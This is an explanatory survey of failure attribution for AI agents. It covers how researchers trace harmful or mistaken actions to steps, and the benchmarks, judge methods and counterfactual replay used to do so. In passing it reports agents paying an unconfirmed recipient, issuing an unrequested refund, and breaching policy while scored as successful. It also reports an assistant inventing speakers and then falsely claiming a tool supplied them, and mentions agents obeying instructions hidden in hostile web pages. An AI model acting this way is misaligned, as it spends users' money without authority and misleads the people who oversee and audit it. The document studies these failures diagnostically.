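# Tracing an AI agent's harmful or mistaken actions to plan steps, tool choices and misread context

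## How an agent comes to act, and what counts as the cause

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model reads its input text and chooses an action, such as a web search or a payment. A separate program carries out the action and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before choosing again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program stops it. These agents answer customers, write software and handle money, so a wrong choice can do damage before anyone has looked at it.

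When an agent does something harmful or mistaken, the people who run it want to know which choice to change. Researchers call the search for the responsible step "failure attribution". A guardrail is a check outside the acting model that judges, blocks or corrects what the agent does. A diagnostic guardrail also explains the cause. The term "diagnostic guardrail" comes from *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper by researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory who set out to trace an action to "specific planning steps, tool selections, or context misinterpretations".

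### The loop and the record it leaves

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write the loop down with very little notation. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, meaning anything that reaches it from outside, and produces an action $a_t$. The choice depends on the whole history up to that point:

$$H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

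Here $o_0$ is the initial input (the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or the user's request) and $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with trained parameters $\theta$. Later observations include tool results, retrieved documents and entries from the agent's stored memory. Actions include tool calls and the reasoning text that the model writes before them. This matters for diagnosis because once the model writes a guess into its reasoning, the guess becomes part of the history, and the model reads it at the next step alongside the facts that a database returned.

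A trajectory is the ordered record of one run. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built software that checks trajectories against the rules in an agent's own instructions. They reduce each trajectory to the system prompt, a list of the available tools with their parameters, and the sequence of messages from user, model and tools. An investigator needs the tool list as much as the messages, because it shows what else the agent could have done. The trajectory does not contain the model's weights, $\theta$. If training left the model with a habit of guessing when it should ask, the trajectory shows only the times it guessed during that run.

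Papers also divide trajectories into steps differently. For its safety verdicts, *AgentDoG* pairs each action with an observation and counts the pair as one step. Qian and colleagues count every observation and every action separately, so one step in *AgentDoG* may be two in their paper. They tag each step as user input, thought, tool call, observation or memory.

### One payment, three descriptions

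A short run in *AgentDoG* shows how hard it can be to classify an agent's mistake. A user asks an assistant to send Zhang Wei a 200 RMB red packet, a gift of money in the messaging app WeChat (step 1). The agent searches the contacts (step 2), and the search tool returns three people called Zhang Wei: a coworker on the product team, a college classmate and a gym trainer (step 3). In its reasoning, the agent notes that the user did not specify which one, appeals to "common usage patterns" and chooses the coworker, then calls the payment tool with the coworker's contact number and the amount of 200 (step 4). The tool reports success (step 5), and the agent tells the user that it has sent the packet.

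An investigator can look for the cause in three places. A plan step is a decision about what to do and in what order. A tool selection is the model's choice of a tool, together with the arguments it passes. A misreading of context occurs when the model concludes something that the text in its context does not establish. The payment to the coworker fits all three definitions.

One can describe the error as a planning failure, because the agent went straight from searching to paying and made no provision for several matches, when it should have asked the user. One can equally describe it as a wrong tool call, because the agent paid when it knew only enough to ask a question. The user supplied the amount, but the agent guessed the recipient. Or one can say the agent misread its context, since it treated a list of three candidates as though it identified the recipient. However, the written reasoning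 acknowledges the ambiguity, so if that text reflects what drove the choice, the model saw the problem and gave it too little weight. Nothing in the record supports the appeal to usage patterns.

How a developer describes the error affects the fix. A developer who blames the plan will add an instruction to ask the user whenever a search returns more than one match. One who blames the tool call will require confirmation before the payment tool runs, which would have given the user a chance to stop this payment whatever the agent's reasoning. One who blames the agent's reading of the search results may train the model on ambiguous results. All three descriptions refer to the same text, step 4, but they differ on what should have happened instead, which is always part of a claim about a cause.

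### The step that shows the failure and the step that decides it

A conventional program often stops with an error message at the point where it failed. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an agent can fail silently, and an early bad decision may have no visible consequence until many steps later. The Zhang Wei record contains no sign of trouble. If the user meant the gym trainer, the money went to the wrong person, but the trajectory still ended with a report of success, and the harm is discovered only when somebody later notices the mistake.

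In longer runs, the mistake and the visible failure are further apart. *DeFA* (2026), which describes a method for tracing errors through a run, gives the example of a team of agents answering a question about film rankings. One agent retrieves a table at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and the failure becomes visible at step 19, when the team outputs a wrong count. The method and the human annotators both place the error at step 16. The retrieval at step 12 contributed to the wrong answer but was not itself the mistake.

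Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this idea the formal definition that most later work uses. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, with $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. Suppose that agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. Replace that action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the replacement turns failure into success:

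$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{if } Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

The decisive step $t^*$ is the earliest $t$ for which $\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = 1$. (The index $i$ is there because Zhang and colleagues studied teams of agents. With a single agent it drops out.)

If the user in the payment example meant the trainer, step 4 is decisive under this definition, because if the agent had asked a question there instead, the user would have answered, the agent would have paid the trainer, and the run would have succeeded. The search at step 2 is not decisive, because searching for the name was not a mistake. A clearer request at step 1 would also have saved the run, but the definition covers only agents' actions, so the user's vagueness can never count as decisive. That restriction makes sense for developers, who can change the agent but not its users.

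The definition has a problem when a run contains more than one error. For example, an agent has to add two invoices, one for 40 euros and one for 60. It misreads the first as 50 at step 2 and the second as 90 at step 5, so it reports a total of 140 instead of 100. Correcting only step 2 would give 130, and correcting only step 5 would give 110. Neither correction produces the right answer, so no step is decisive, even though the run contains two errors.

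Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by specifying that, after the correction, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Correcting step 2 then also makes step 5 correct, the total comes to 100, and step 2 is decisive. Correcting step 5 still leaves the earlier misreading in place. But the clause can make a harmless mistake decisive. Suppose that at step 1 the agent had written a wrong invoice date in a note that nothing later used. If we correct the date and make every later action correct as well, the run succeeds, so on a literal reading step 1 becomes the decisive step. No sensible annotator would choose step 1, but the formula does not rule it out, so the annotator has to rely on judgment.

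The test can also pick out too many steps. If the agent in the example misread only the first invoice and then, at step 5, saw a statement with the correct total and ignored the mismatch, correcting either step would make the run succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps may pass the test and takes the earliest because the benchmark's annotation protocol does. This choice is a convention, and a developer who can do little about misread digits may gain more from repairing the check at step 5.

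Theorists of causation call the case of the two misread invoices overdetermination. Under the but-for test, the simple account of causes that *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) traces to the philosopher David Lewis, A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. In the standard counterexample, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest where one match is enough to start the fire. Neither match passes the test, because the forest would have burned without it. The theory of actual causality instead applies the but-for test under an assumption about the other factors. If we assume the agent had read the second invoice correctly, the first misreading makes the difference between 110 and 100, so it counts as a cause. The same argument works for the second misreading.

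That yields two causes but doesn't rank them. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which concerns losses made by financial agents, divides the responsibility using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could enter. If the two misreadings are introduced one at a time, the first makes the total wrong and the second adds nothing to the failure, so each receives half the responsibility when averaged over the two possible orders. For somebody who wants to repair the agent, "half each" is probably more useful than "step 2" or "no step".

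All of these tests assume agreement on what a correct action would have been. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether such agreement exists. In its opening example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts that they start by writing code, so the two blame different steps. When experts annotated failed runs independently for the study, they disagreed about the responsible step in up to about 60% of cases. According to *DoVer* (2025), disagreement can also arise because an agent may attempt a task several times within one session, and each attempt can have its own decisive error.

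Some researchers have chosen other targets. According to *DCFA* (2026), the AgentDebug project looks for the mistake that sets off a cascade of distorted reasoning, while the TRAIL dataset records every error in a run. An investigator who listed every error would report both misread invoices without saying which to fix first.

The definition describes an experiment in which somebody corrects a step and runs the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that much of the field instead has a person or a language model read the finished record, which cannot separate a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. The annotators who labelled Who&When, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues published with their definition, also worked from logs. Their guideline told them to choose the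 agent with the most serious mistake when several had erred, which is a different criterion from the one in the definition. If two agents had shared the invoice task, annotators following the guideline would choose the 30-euro error at step 5, while the formula would give the 10-euro error at step 2.

### What a verdict leaves out, and runs that end well

Many guardrails return one of two labels, safe or unsafe. *AgentDoG* defines a whole trajectory as unsafe if at least one of its steps is unsafe. This is better than checking only the final message, which in the Zhang Wei run is a polite confirmation that would pass any filter. But the label doesn't record which step was unsafe, how the agent went wrong or where the problem entered the run. A developer told only that the payment was "unsafe" has no basis for choosing between a new instruction, a confirmation screen and more training.

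The definition of the decisive step is also limited because it applies only to failed runs. The Zhang Wei record doesn't show which contact the user meant. If the user meant the coworker, then $Z(\tau) = 0$, the run is a success, and no step can be decisive. But the agent still spent someone's money on a guess, and a similar guess may be wrong for the next user who has three contacts with the same name.

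Qian and colleagues built their argument on a case of this type. A customer asks for an update on a delayed shipment, and the agent issues a refund. The business has paid out money that nobody requested, but the customer may well be pleased and no tool reports an error, so a method triggered only by failures would miss the mistake. In their example, the agent issues the refund because its stored memory holds a record of earlier refunds that earned high scores, and it generalises from that record instead of answering the customer's question.

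Agents may often reach an acceptable result while violating procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs on τ-bench, which tests agents on airline and retail customer service under written policies. It found that between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes involved a violation of procedure, such as a breach of policy or a false statement to the customer. These figures depend on the judgement of GPT-5, which was also one of the three models tested, though the researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand.

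Some violations are also more serious than others. Sharma and colleagues describe an airline run in which the agent cancelled two duplicate bookings, left the database in exactly the right state and earned a perfect benchmark score. Their software marked the run down, in part for overly polite or subjective phrasing, which hardly matters. It also flagged that the agent had never looked the bookings up again to confirm the cancellations. They had gone through, but if the cancellation tool had failed silently, the agent would have left the customer believing that a booking she still had was cancelled.

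Two lines of research have grown out of these two situations. Failure attribution, which Zhang and colleagues defined in its present form in May 2025, starts from a run that went wrong. In early 2026, Qian and colleagues proposed attribution for any action, whatever its outcome, and *AgentDoG* adopted their method. This second approach starts from a single action and looks for the parts of the history that made the model likely to take it. The two approaches can give different answers because a step can influence an action without being faulty. For example, the list of three contacts was accurate, but the payment to the coworker still depended on it.

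## Finding the responsible step by reading the record

Reading the finished record is the simplest way to look for the responsible step, since nobody has to run the agent again, but it is slow work for people. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in the Who&When dataset. Zhang and colleagues, who built the dataset, then tested whether a language model could do the job. A model used this way, known as a judge, receives the log of a failed run and has to name the agent and the step responsible.

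### Three ways to show a judge the log

In the all-at-once procedure, the judge receives the user's question and the complete log in a single call. It has to name the agent directly responsible for the wrong answer, give the number of the step where that agent first went wrong, and explain its choice. It must name an agent even if it sees no obvious mistake.

The step-by-step method shows the judge step 1 of the log, then steps 1 and 2, and so on. After each addition, the judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the solution. The search ends at the first "yes", and the method reports that step as the responsible one. For the payment to Zhang Wei, a good judge would answer "no" to the contact search and "yes" to the transfer.

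Binary search also starts by giving the judge the whole log, but the judge predicts only whether the most critical mistake is in the upper or lower half. It then receives that half and repeats the process until a single step remains.

The procedures differ a good deal in cost. Suppose a log has $n$ steps of $T$ tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), and the question and instructions take up $C$ tokens. All-at-once reads $C + nT$ tokens. Step-by-step reads the early steps again at every call, so a judge that stops at step $s$ has made $s$ calls and read

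$$sC + T\,\frac{s(s+1)}{2}$$

tokens. Binary search needs about $\log_2 n$ calls, and because each call covers half as much of the log as the one before, the log text adds up to less than $2nT$. For a log of 130 steps, the longest in Who&When, all-at-once takes one call, binary search eight, and step-by-step as many as 130.

Each procedure also has a typical error. A judge that reads the whole record at once often blames the right agent but the wrong step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty language models have in retrieving one detail from a long text. A step-by-step judge can stop too early by objecting to a sound step. If it wrongly objected to just 5% of sound steps, it would have a 23% chance of reaching step 30. It also has to rule on each action before seeing what the action led to. A judge using binary search can't recover from choosing the wrong half. If it chose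 correctly 90% of the time, it would make eight correct choices in a row in only 43% of its attempts.

### The scores on Who&When

The failed runs in Who&When come from 127 teams of agents. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of these teams, each for a particular question, and their logs are five to ten steps long. The remaining 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with specialities such as web browsing and reading files, and have up to 130 steps. All the questions are from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of practical research tasks.

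Each expert labelled a third of the logs and flagged the labels they were unsure of, between 15% and 30% depending on the expert. All three discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, and then each checked a colleague's work. The published labels are therefore a negotiated consensus, and we can't use them to measure how often three people working alone would have chosen the same step.

The judge in the main experiment was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The percentages below are averages over four conditions: short and long logs, each with and without the correct answer to the user's question. The token counts are for the long Magentic-One logs.

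| Procedure | Correct agent | Correct step | Tokens per long log |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | none |

The two figures that later papers usually quote, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, come from different procedures. The step figure is also barely better than guessing. On short logs, when the procedures weren't given the correct answer, all three did worse than chance. A random choice would be right 19% of the time, while the best procedure, binary search, was right 17% of the time.

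Knowing the correct answer helped in most conditions. Step-by-step accuracy rose from 15% to 26% on short logs but fell slightly on long ones. Developers can use this advantage when they test an agent on questions with known answers, but not when the agent is working for customers, whose questions don't come with known answers.

Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps all three procedures almost never found the labelled step. Models that write out long reasoning before answering were not consistently more accurate. Using the step-by-step procedure on the long logs, OpenAI's o1 found 14% of the labelled steps, DeepSeek's R1 found 7%, and GPT-4o found 8%.

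A prediction close to the responsible step may still be useful. On the long logs, all-at-once came within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time, which would leave a developer eleven steps to read instead of a hundred. Zhang and colleagues also tried using all-at-once to pick the agent and then step-by-step to search only that agent's actions. This raised exact-step accuracy on the long logs to 12%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as all-at-once alone.

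The agent figures also need caution, because an agent may act many times in one run. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a judge can name the right agent but the wrong action. Naming the agent is still enough for some purposes. Across the full set of Magentic-One logs, every procedure identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, as the experts had, so a developer who only wanted to know which agent to work on first could have relied on any of them.

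### Newer scores on the same logs

Those results describe models that are now well out of date. In October 2026, *DeFA* reported step-by-step results on all 184 logs for three language models, which found the exact step in 22%, 23% and 27% of them. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 average of 14.2%. *DeFA* counts every log equally, and about two thirds of the logs are short ones, on which judges do better, whereas the 2025 average gives the 58 long logs as much weight as the 126 short ones. Pooled the same way as in *DeFA*, GPT-4o's step-by-step results are 13% without the correct answer and 20% with it, and random guessing gets 14%. So there has been progress, but much less than the near doubling from 14.2% to 27% would imply.

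*DeFA* also reports that step-by-step judging picked a step within three steps of the labeled one about 60% of the time. This is a lenient test on short logs, because a judge that always picked step 4 of a seven-step log would pass every time.

The position of the errors may also inflate some methods' scores. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports that decisive errors in Who&When tend to fall early in the run. This would help a method that stops at the first suspicious step, but the same method might do worse on agents that usually go wrong near the end. Papers also differ in whether they give methods the correct answer to the agent's task. *BLADE* (2026) withholds it from every method it compares, which is closer to the situation of someone investigating a deployed agent.

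Other researchers have trained models specifically to find the responsible step. One such model, AgenTracer, was trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026).

### Searching a trace for every error

The logs in Who&When read like a conversation. Companies that run agents usually keep a less readable record, a structured file in which monitoring software logs every operation. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 148 such files, called traces. Each logged operation in a trace, such as a call to the model or to a tool, is a "span", which is often smaller than a step in other papers.

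In a harder task, the judge had to list every error in each trace, with its span and type. Four annotators had found 841 errors, or nearly six per trace. The main measure, joint accuracy, gives credit only when the judge gets both the span and the type right.

The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a joint accuracy of 18% on traces of web research and 5% on traces of software repair. When scored only on locating the error, it reached 55% and 24%. Length was part of the difficulty, since the average software trace ran to more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight judges (o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) could not process the software traces at all. Every judge in the study dates from May 2025 or earlier, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current models handle long files.

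The breakdown by type of error will probably stay useful longer than the overall scores, because it shows which causes are hard to see in a record. Deshpande and colleagues scored each type with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only when a judge finds most of the real errors and raises few false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did fairly well at spotting agents that had drifted from their goal (0.70) or misread a tool's output (0.67). Wrong tool choices were harder to spot, and most judges scored 0.08 or less, although o3 reached 0.53. Almost every judge scored zero on what the paper calls context handling failures, where an agent loses track of an earlier instruction or fact, and the best score was 0.18.

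In one example of a context handling failure, the agent's instructions told it not to print more than 500 characters, and it later printed a tool's entire output. Neither passage looks wrong by itself, so the judge has to connect an instruction at the start of the trace with a much later action. This may be why this type of failure is so difficult.

When reviewers re-examined 63 of the traces, they changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of the spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement, but it is weaker evidence that the labels are reliable than it seems, because the reviewers were revising existing labels, and it is easier to accept somebody else's label than to arrive at it independently. Most spans in the dataset also contain no error, so there was often nothing to dispute.

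### Checking a run against rules

A judge reading a raw trace has to notice every contradiction without help. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that first runs a series of checks and then gives the judge the results.

The checks are constraints, which are conditions that a correct run should satisfy. A language model writes some of them from the agent's tool specifications and the company's written policy, if there is one. It writes others as it goes through the run, based on what has happened so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether the constraint applies to a given step, and an assertion, which the step either satisfies or violates. Code tests assertions about numbers or formats, and a language model tests those that depend on meaning. AgentRx lists each violation with its step number and the evidence. The judge then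 reads the list with the log and names the responsible step and the type of failure. It can disregard a violation that looks irrelevant.

In the paper's example, a shopping agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a constraint that counts the options in the tool's result, and the count isn't 11. Comparing the two numbers exposes the misread context, and this comparison is much easier to check than an opinion about the agent's reasoning. For the Zhang Wei payment, a similar constraint might require the user's request or a later reply to uniquely identify the recipient, and step 4 would violate that constraint.

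Barke and colleagues tested the system on 170 failed runs they had labelled by hand. The plain judge in the table is GPT-5, given the log and a description of the failure types but no checks.

| Runs | Number | Median steps | Plain judge, exact step | AgentRx, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
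| Magentic-One | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier datasets | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper reports a larger gain, an average improvement of 75% over the method of Zhang and colleagues, whose prompt the researchers adapted for the comparison. On the retail runs, for example, exact-step accuracy rose from 19% to 43%. But the plain judge had already reached 30%, so nearly half of that improvement came without the constraints. The AgentRx column also uses the best configuration for each group of runs. For the cloud incidents, that configuration included a checklist of questions about failure types but no constraint violations. The constraints seem to help most on the retail runs, where the agent has a written policy to follow, and on the mixed runs.

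The 36% score on the Magentic-One runs cannot be compared directly with the much lower 2025 scores for the same team of agents. The runs come from Who&When, but Barke and colleagues sampled the logs and relabelled them under a different definition.

AgentRx costs about $0.18 per run in its cheaper mode, against $0.05 for the plain judge. It can also mislead the judge, because a real violation isn't always the cause of the failure. In one Magentic-One run, the agent coordinating the team wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned the rest of the work around it. Much later, at step 51, a content filter blocked an action. The evidence given to the judge focused on the block, and the judge named that as the cause. In another case, the fault was in the infrastructure because an endpoint had failed, but most of the violations concerned how the agent had written its query.

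According to the hand labels, misinterpreted tool output caused about a fifth of the retail failures and a third of the failures in each of the other groups. In retail, the most common cause was a request that left out necessary information, which led to 13 of the 39 failures. The payment to Zhang Wei also began with such a request. In the paper's breakdown by type, AgentRx classified none of the 13 retail failures correctly, with or without the constraints.

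### How far experts agree on the step

A score for finding "the" responsible step means little if competent people choose different ones. Barke and colleagues had three annotators label 30 of their runs independently and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average over the three pairs of annotators was 0.89, which is very high.

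For MP-Bench, a set of 289 failed runs, In and colleagues had three experts each judge every step in every run. Of the steps that at least one expert held responsible for a failure, only 16% were blamed by all three, while 56% were blamed by only one expert.

The most likely explanation is that the two groups of annotators were answering different questions. Barke and colleagues asked for one step, the earliest failure from which the run never recovered. Their annotators shared guidelines and a fixed list of failure types, and some of the runs were only a few steps long. In and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance about what a correct run should look like, and their experts could mark as many steps as they wanted. A shared rule helps annotators agree, but the step they identify can depend on which rule was chosen.

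In one Who&When run, the original annotators blamed an early failure by a web-browsing agent. Barke and colleagues argued that the coordinating agent recovered from that failure by passing the work to a file-reading agent, and that the run could no longer recover only after an agent later invented a file path. A developer might reasonably want to fix both mistakes, but a benchmark with one label per run would mark one of these answers wrong.

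Some researchers have therefore given up the single label. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels a set of contributing steps for each run. If an agent keeps sending the same unsuccessful query, for example, every attempt after the first counts as a contributing step, because the agent should have adapted. In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts blamed them, and ask the judge for a ranking of its own. They compare the two with a standard measure from search engines:

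$$\text{nDCG@}K = \frac{1}{D_{\text{ideal}}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{g_k}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

The gain $g_k$ increases with the number of experts who blamed the step the judge ranked $k$th, and $D_{\text{ideal}}$ is the same sum for the best possible ranking. A judge therefore gets most of its score by ranking the steps that the most experts blamed near the top, but it also gets some credit for a step that only one expert blamed.

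On this measure, with $K = 5$, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.82 and 0.50. In and colleagues conclude that the models are capable enough, and that judges looked incompetent on Who&When because the benchmark was badly designed.

They are probably partly right, since a judge that gets no credit for naming a defensible step will look worse than it is. But disagreement among experts can't account for scores near zero on the longest Who&When logs, because a judge that regularly picked defensible steps would sometimes pick the labelled one. The long runs in MP-Bench also remain difficult under the more generous measure. The comparison also combines a new scoring method with newer models, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the improvement.

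### Errors planted on purpose

Another way around the disagreement is to introduce the error deliberately. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, starts from successful runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inject an error at one step and keep the run only if the outcome changes from success to failure. They know which step they altered in each of the resulting 12,326 failed runs, so no annotator has to identify it.

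A planted error may look different from a natural one. Xu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Auditing Failure Attribution* with a deliberately crude statistical classifier that uses only the words of one step at a time. It ought to fail, because some mistakes can't be recognized without the earlier steps. In one of their examples, an agent playing a household text game declares that a book is ready to be placed, which is a mistake only because an earlier step noted that the book wasn't there.

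Nevertheless, on 311 runs of this game-playing agent, the classifier found the planted error every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found it in 59% of them. The classifier evidently recognized the spoiled steps by their wording. On runs from a second system, it found 95% of the errors.

The game runs had another flaw. In all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the spoiled step, and models trained on these runs learned to rely on that. Xu and Gao trained two small models as judges, and both scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, those scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. A developer who chose a judge by its benchmark score would have picked one of the trained models, which often identified the wrong step when the reasoning continued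 past the error.

Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a dataset that mixes planted errors with natural ones, which agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 and the crude classifier tied at 50% overall, but on the natural failures alone, GPT-4.1 found 55% of the faulty steps and the classifier found 20%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model, did no better than GPT-4.1 on the natural failures. These figures are rough because there were only 55 natural failures, but they are more relevant to a developer than the scores on planted errors, since a deployed agent's mistakes are natural.

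The choice of measure can be just as misleading. A third dataset, Aegis, tests whether a model can identify which agents in a team were at fault. Under a common measure that gives partial credit, GPT-4.1 scored 50%, and a program that blamed every agent scored 49%. When Xu and Gao gave credit only for naming exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 21% and the program scored 1.5%.

### How much to trust the record

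The record may leave out things that the agent saw. When a web-browsing agent failed in Who&When, the annotators had to visit the websites themselves to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it, but a website may change between the run and the visit. In *TRAIL*, the annotators checked nothing outside the trace because the judges couldn't either. That makes the comparison fair, but an error that only the original web page would reveal goes unlabelled. Some benchmark makers now try to supply more of what happened. According to *CatchBench* (2026), TraceElephant, the dataset introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), gives judges a fuller view of the execution.

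The agent's written reasoning is often missing as well. Only two of the eight text-based systems in Who&When Pro record it. Judges rely heavily on this reasoning to find the error. When Xu and Gao removed it from the game-playing runs, leaving only the actions and results, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 fell from 56–59% to 11–15%.

It is therefore important to know whether the reasoning is true. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reports the considerations that led to the action. Nothing in how an agent works guarantees that the reasoning is faithful. The model writes its reasoning as it writes everything else, by producing likely text, and parts of the context can influence the action without appearing in the reasoning.

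The planted errors illustrate the problem because their cause is known. Who&When Pro spoils a step by adding an instruction to the model's prompt for that step. A reader who has only the agent's steps will find a mistaken statement, such as the one about the book, and will probably conclude that the agent lost track of where the book was. That reader has found the right step but missed the added instruction that caused the mistake. The same can happen with a real agent if it follows an instruction hidden in a hostile web page and the log doesn't preserve the page.

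Sometimes the record shows a mismatch between what an agent said it would do and what it did. In one trace from *TRAIL*, the agent wrote that it would now call its search agent with a detailed task, but the code it then produced only printed the task, so no search took place. An investigator who read the reasoning and skipped the code would think that the search had happened.

An agent's later account of its own behaviour is even weaker evidence. Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026) describes an assistant that an engineer at a software-monitoring company built to help visitors plan their time at a conference. When the engineer asked it for famous speakers, it named Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and a "founder of Stability AI" who doesn't exist. The engineer then asked where it had found Altman. The assistant denied guessing and said it had called a tool named getTracks,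 which returned every track at the conference with its speakers.

The assistant had called getTracks, but the tool's output, recorded in the trace, contained only a track's identifier, name, colour and description, and no speakers. The false explanation was persuasive because half of it was true. Anyone who checked only the list of tools used would have found getTracks there and believed the rest.

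The program that runs the agent records the tool calls and results, so they are good evidence of what the agent did and received, as long as the logging is complete. The reasoning and later explanations come from the model, so an investigator has to check them against the program's records. AgentRx's recount of the T-shirts is one such check. Sentry's engineer wrote another, a test that fails whenever the assistant names a person who appears in neither the tool's output nor the speaker database.

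Even with a complete trace, the engineer had more than one step to blame. A router, the component that decides how to handle each question, had sent this one down a path where getTracks was the only source of data. The assistant therefore could not have given the correct answer, but it could have replied "I don't know." The engineer changed the routing and also instructed the assistant never to name a speaker that a tool hadn't returned. Sentry attributes the names to the model's training data, which is a reasonable guess, but the trace can show only that they did not come from the tool.

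## Testing a suspected cause by changing a step and running again

Sentry's engineer could show that the speakers' names had not come from the tool. That did not show whether better routing would have produced a correct answer, and the only way to find out is to change the routing and ask the question again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that attributing a failure to a step requires this kind of experiment, which researchers call counterfactual replay. An investigator returns a recorded run to the point just before a suspected step, changes that step and lets the agent continue from there.

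### Restoring, replacing and running on

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score models that diagnose failures. Their procedure has five parts:

1. Restore the agent's context and surroundings to their state just before step $t$.
2. Carry out a replacement action $a'$ instead of the original action $a_t$, and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent finish the task alone, and check the outcome.
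4. Go back to the same point and do the same with the original action $a_t$.
5. Repeat both versions $k$ times and compare the success rates.

If $m'$ of the $k$ continuations succeed after the replacement and $m$ of the $k$ succeed after the original action, the estimated effect of the replacement is

$$\hat{d} = \frac{m'}{k} - \frac{m}{k}$$

Canale and Soulis call the second term a placebo. It measures how often the agent would have recovered on a second try with no help.

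An investigator can test a plan in the same way by editing its text, or test an observation by substituting a different tool result. In the payment to Zhang Wei, the investigator could replace the payment with a question to the user, or edit the search result to list only the gym trainer. If the user meant the trainer, either change would send the money to the right person. But the original search result was accurate, so a changed outcome doesn't by itself show that the replaced part was a mistake.

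Restoring the earlier state takes more than a log of messages. *DoVer* could not restart agents from the published Who&When logs, so it collected new failures and saved a checkpoint at every step, including the messages sent to each model and the browsing history. Canale and Soulis built a simulated back office for an online shop. Before each test, their software repeats every earlier action and confirms that each result matches the record byte for byte.

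### Why one rerun proves little

Suppose an agent books a non-refundable hotel room for a customer who asked for a refundable one, and the investigator suspects the search at step 8, which left out that requirement. The numbers here are invented. The investigator restarts the agent 20 times from step 8 with the original search, and it books the right room twice. With a corrected search, it succeeds 13 times out of 20. The difference and its standard error are

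$$\hat{d} = \frac{13}{20} - \frac{2}{20} = 0.55, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{20} + \frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{20}} \approx 0.126$$

A 95% confidence interval is roughly $0.55 \pm 1.96 \times 0.126$, or 30 to 80 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for samples this small, gives 25 to 73 points. The corrected search almost certainly helps, but the size of the benefit is still quite uncertain after 40 reruns.

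Suppose the investigator had run the corrected version only once. If the true success rate is 65%, that run would have a 35% chance of failing, and a failure would lead the investigator to wrongly rule out step 8. Testing many steps makes the opposite mistake likely, which is blaming a step that didn't cause the problem. If the agent recovers 10% of the time without any correction, trying a change that has no effect once at each of ten steps gives a 65% chance of at least one success. With thirty steps, the chance is 96%.

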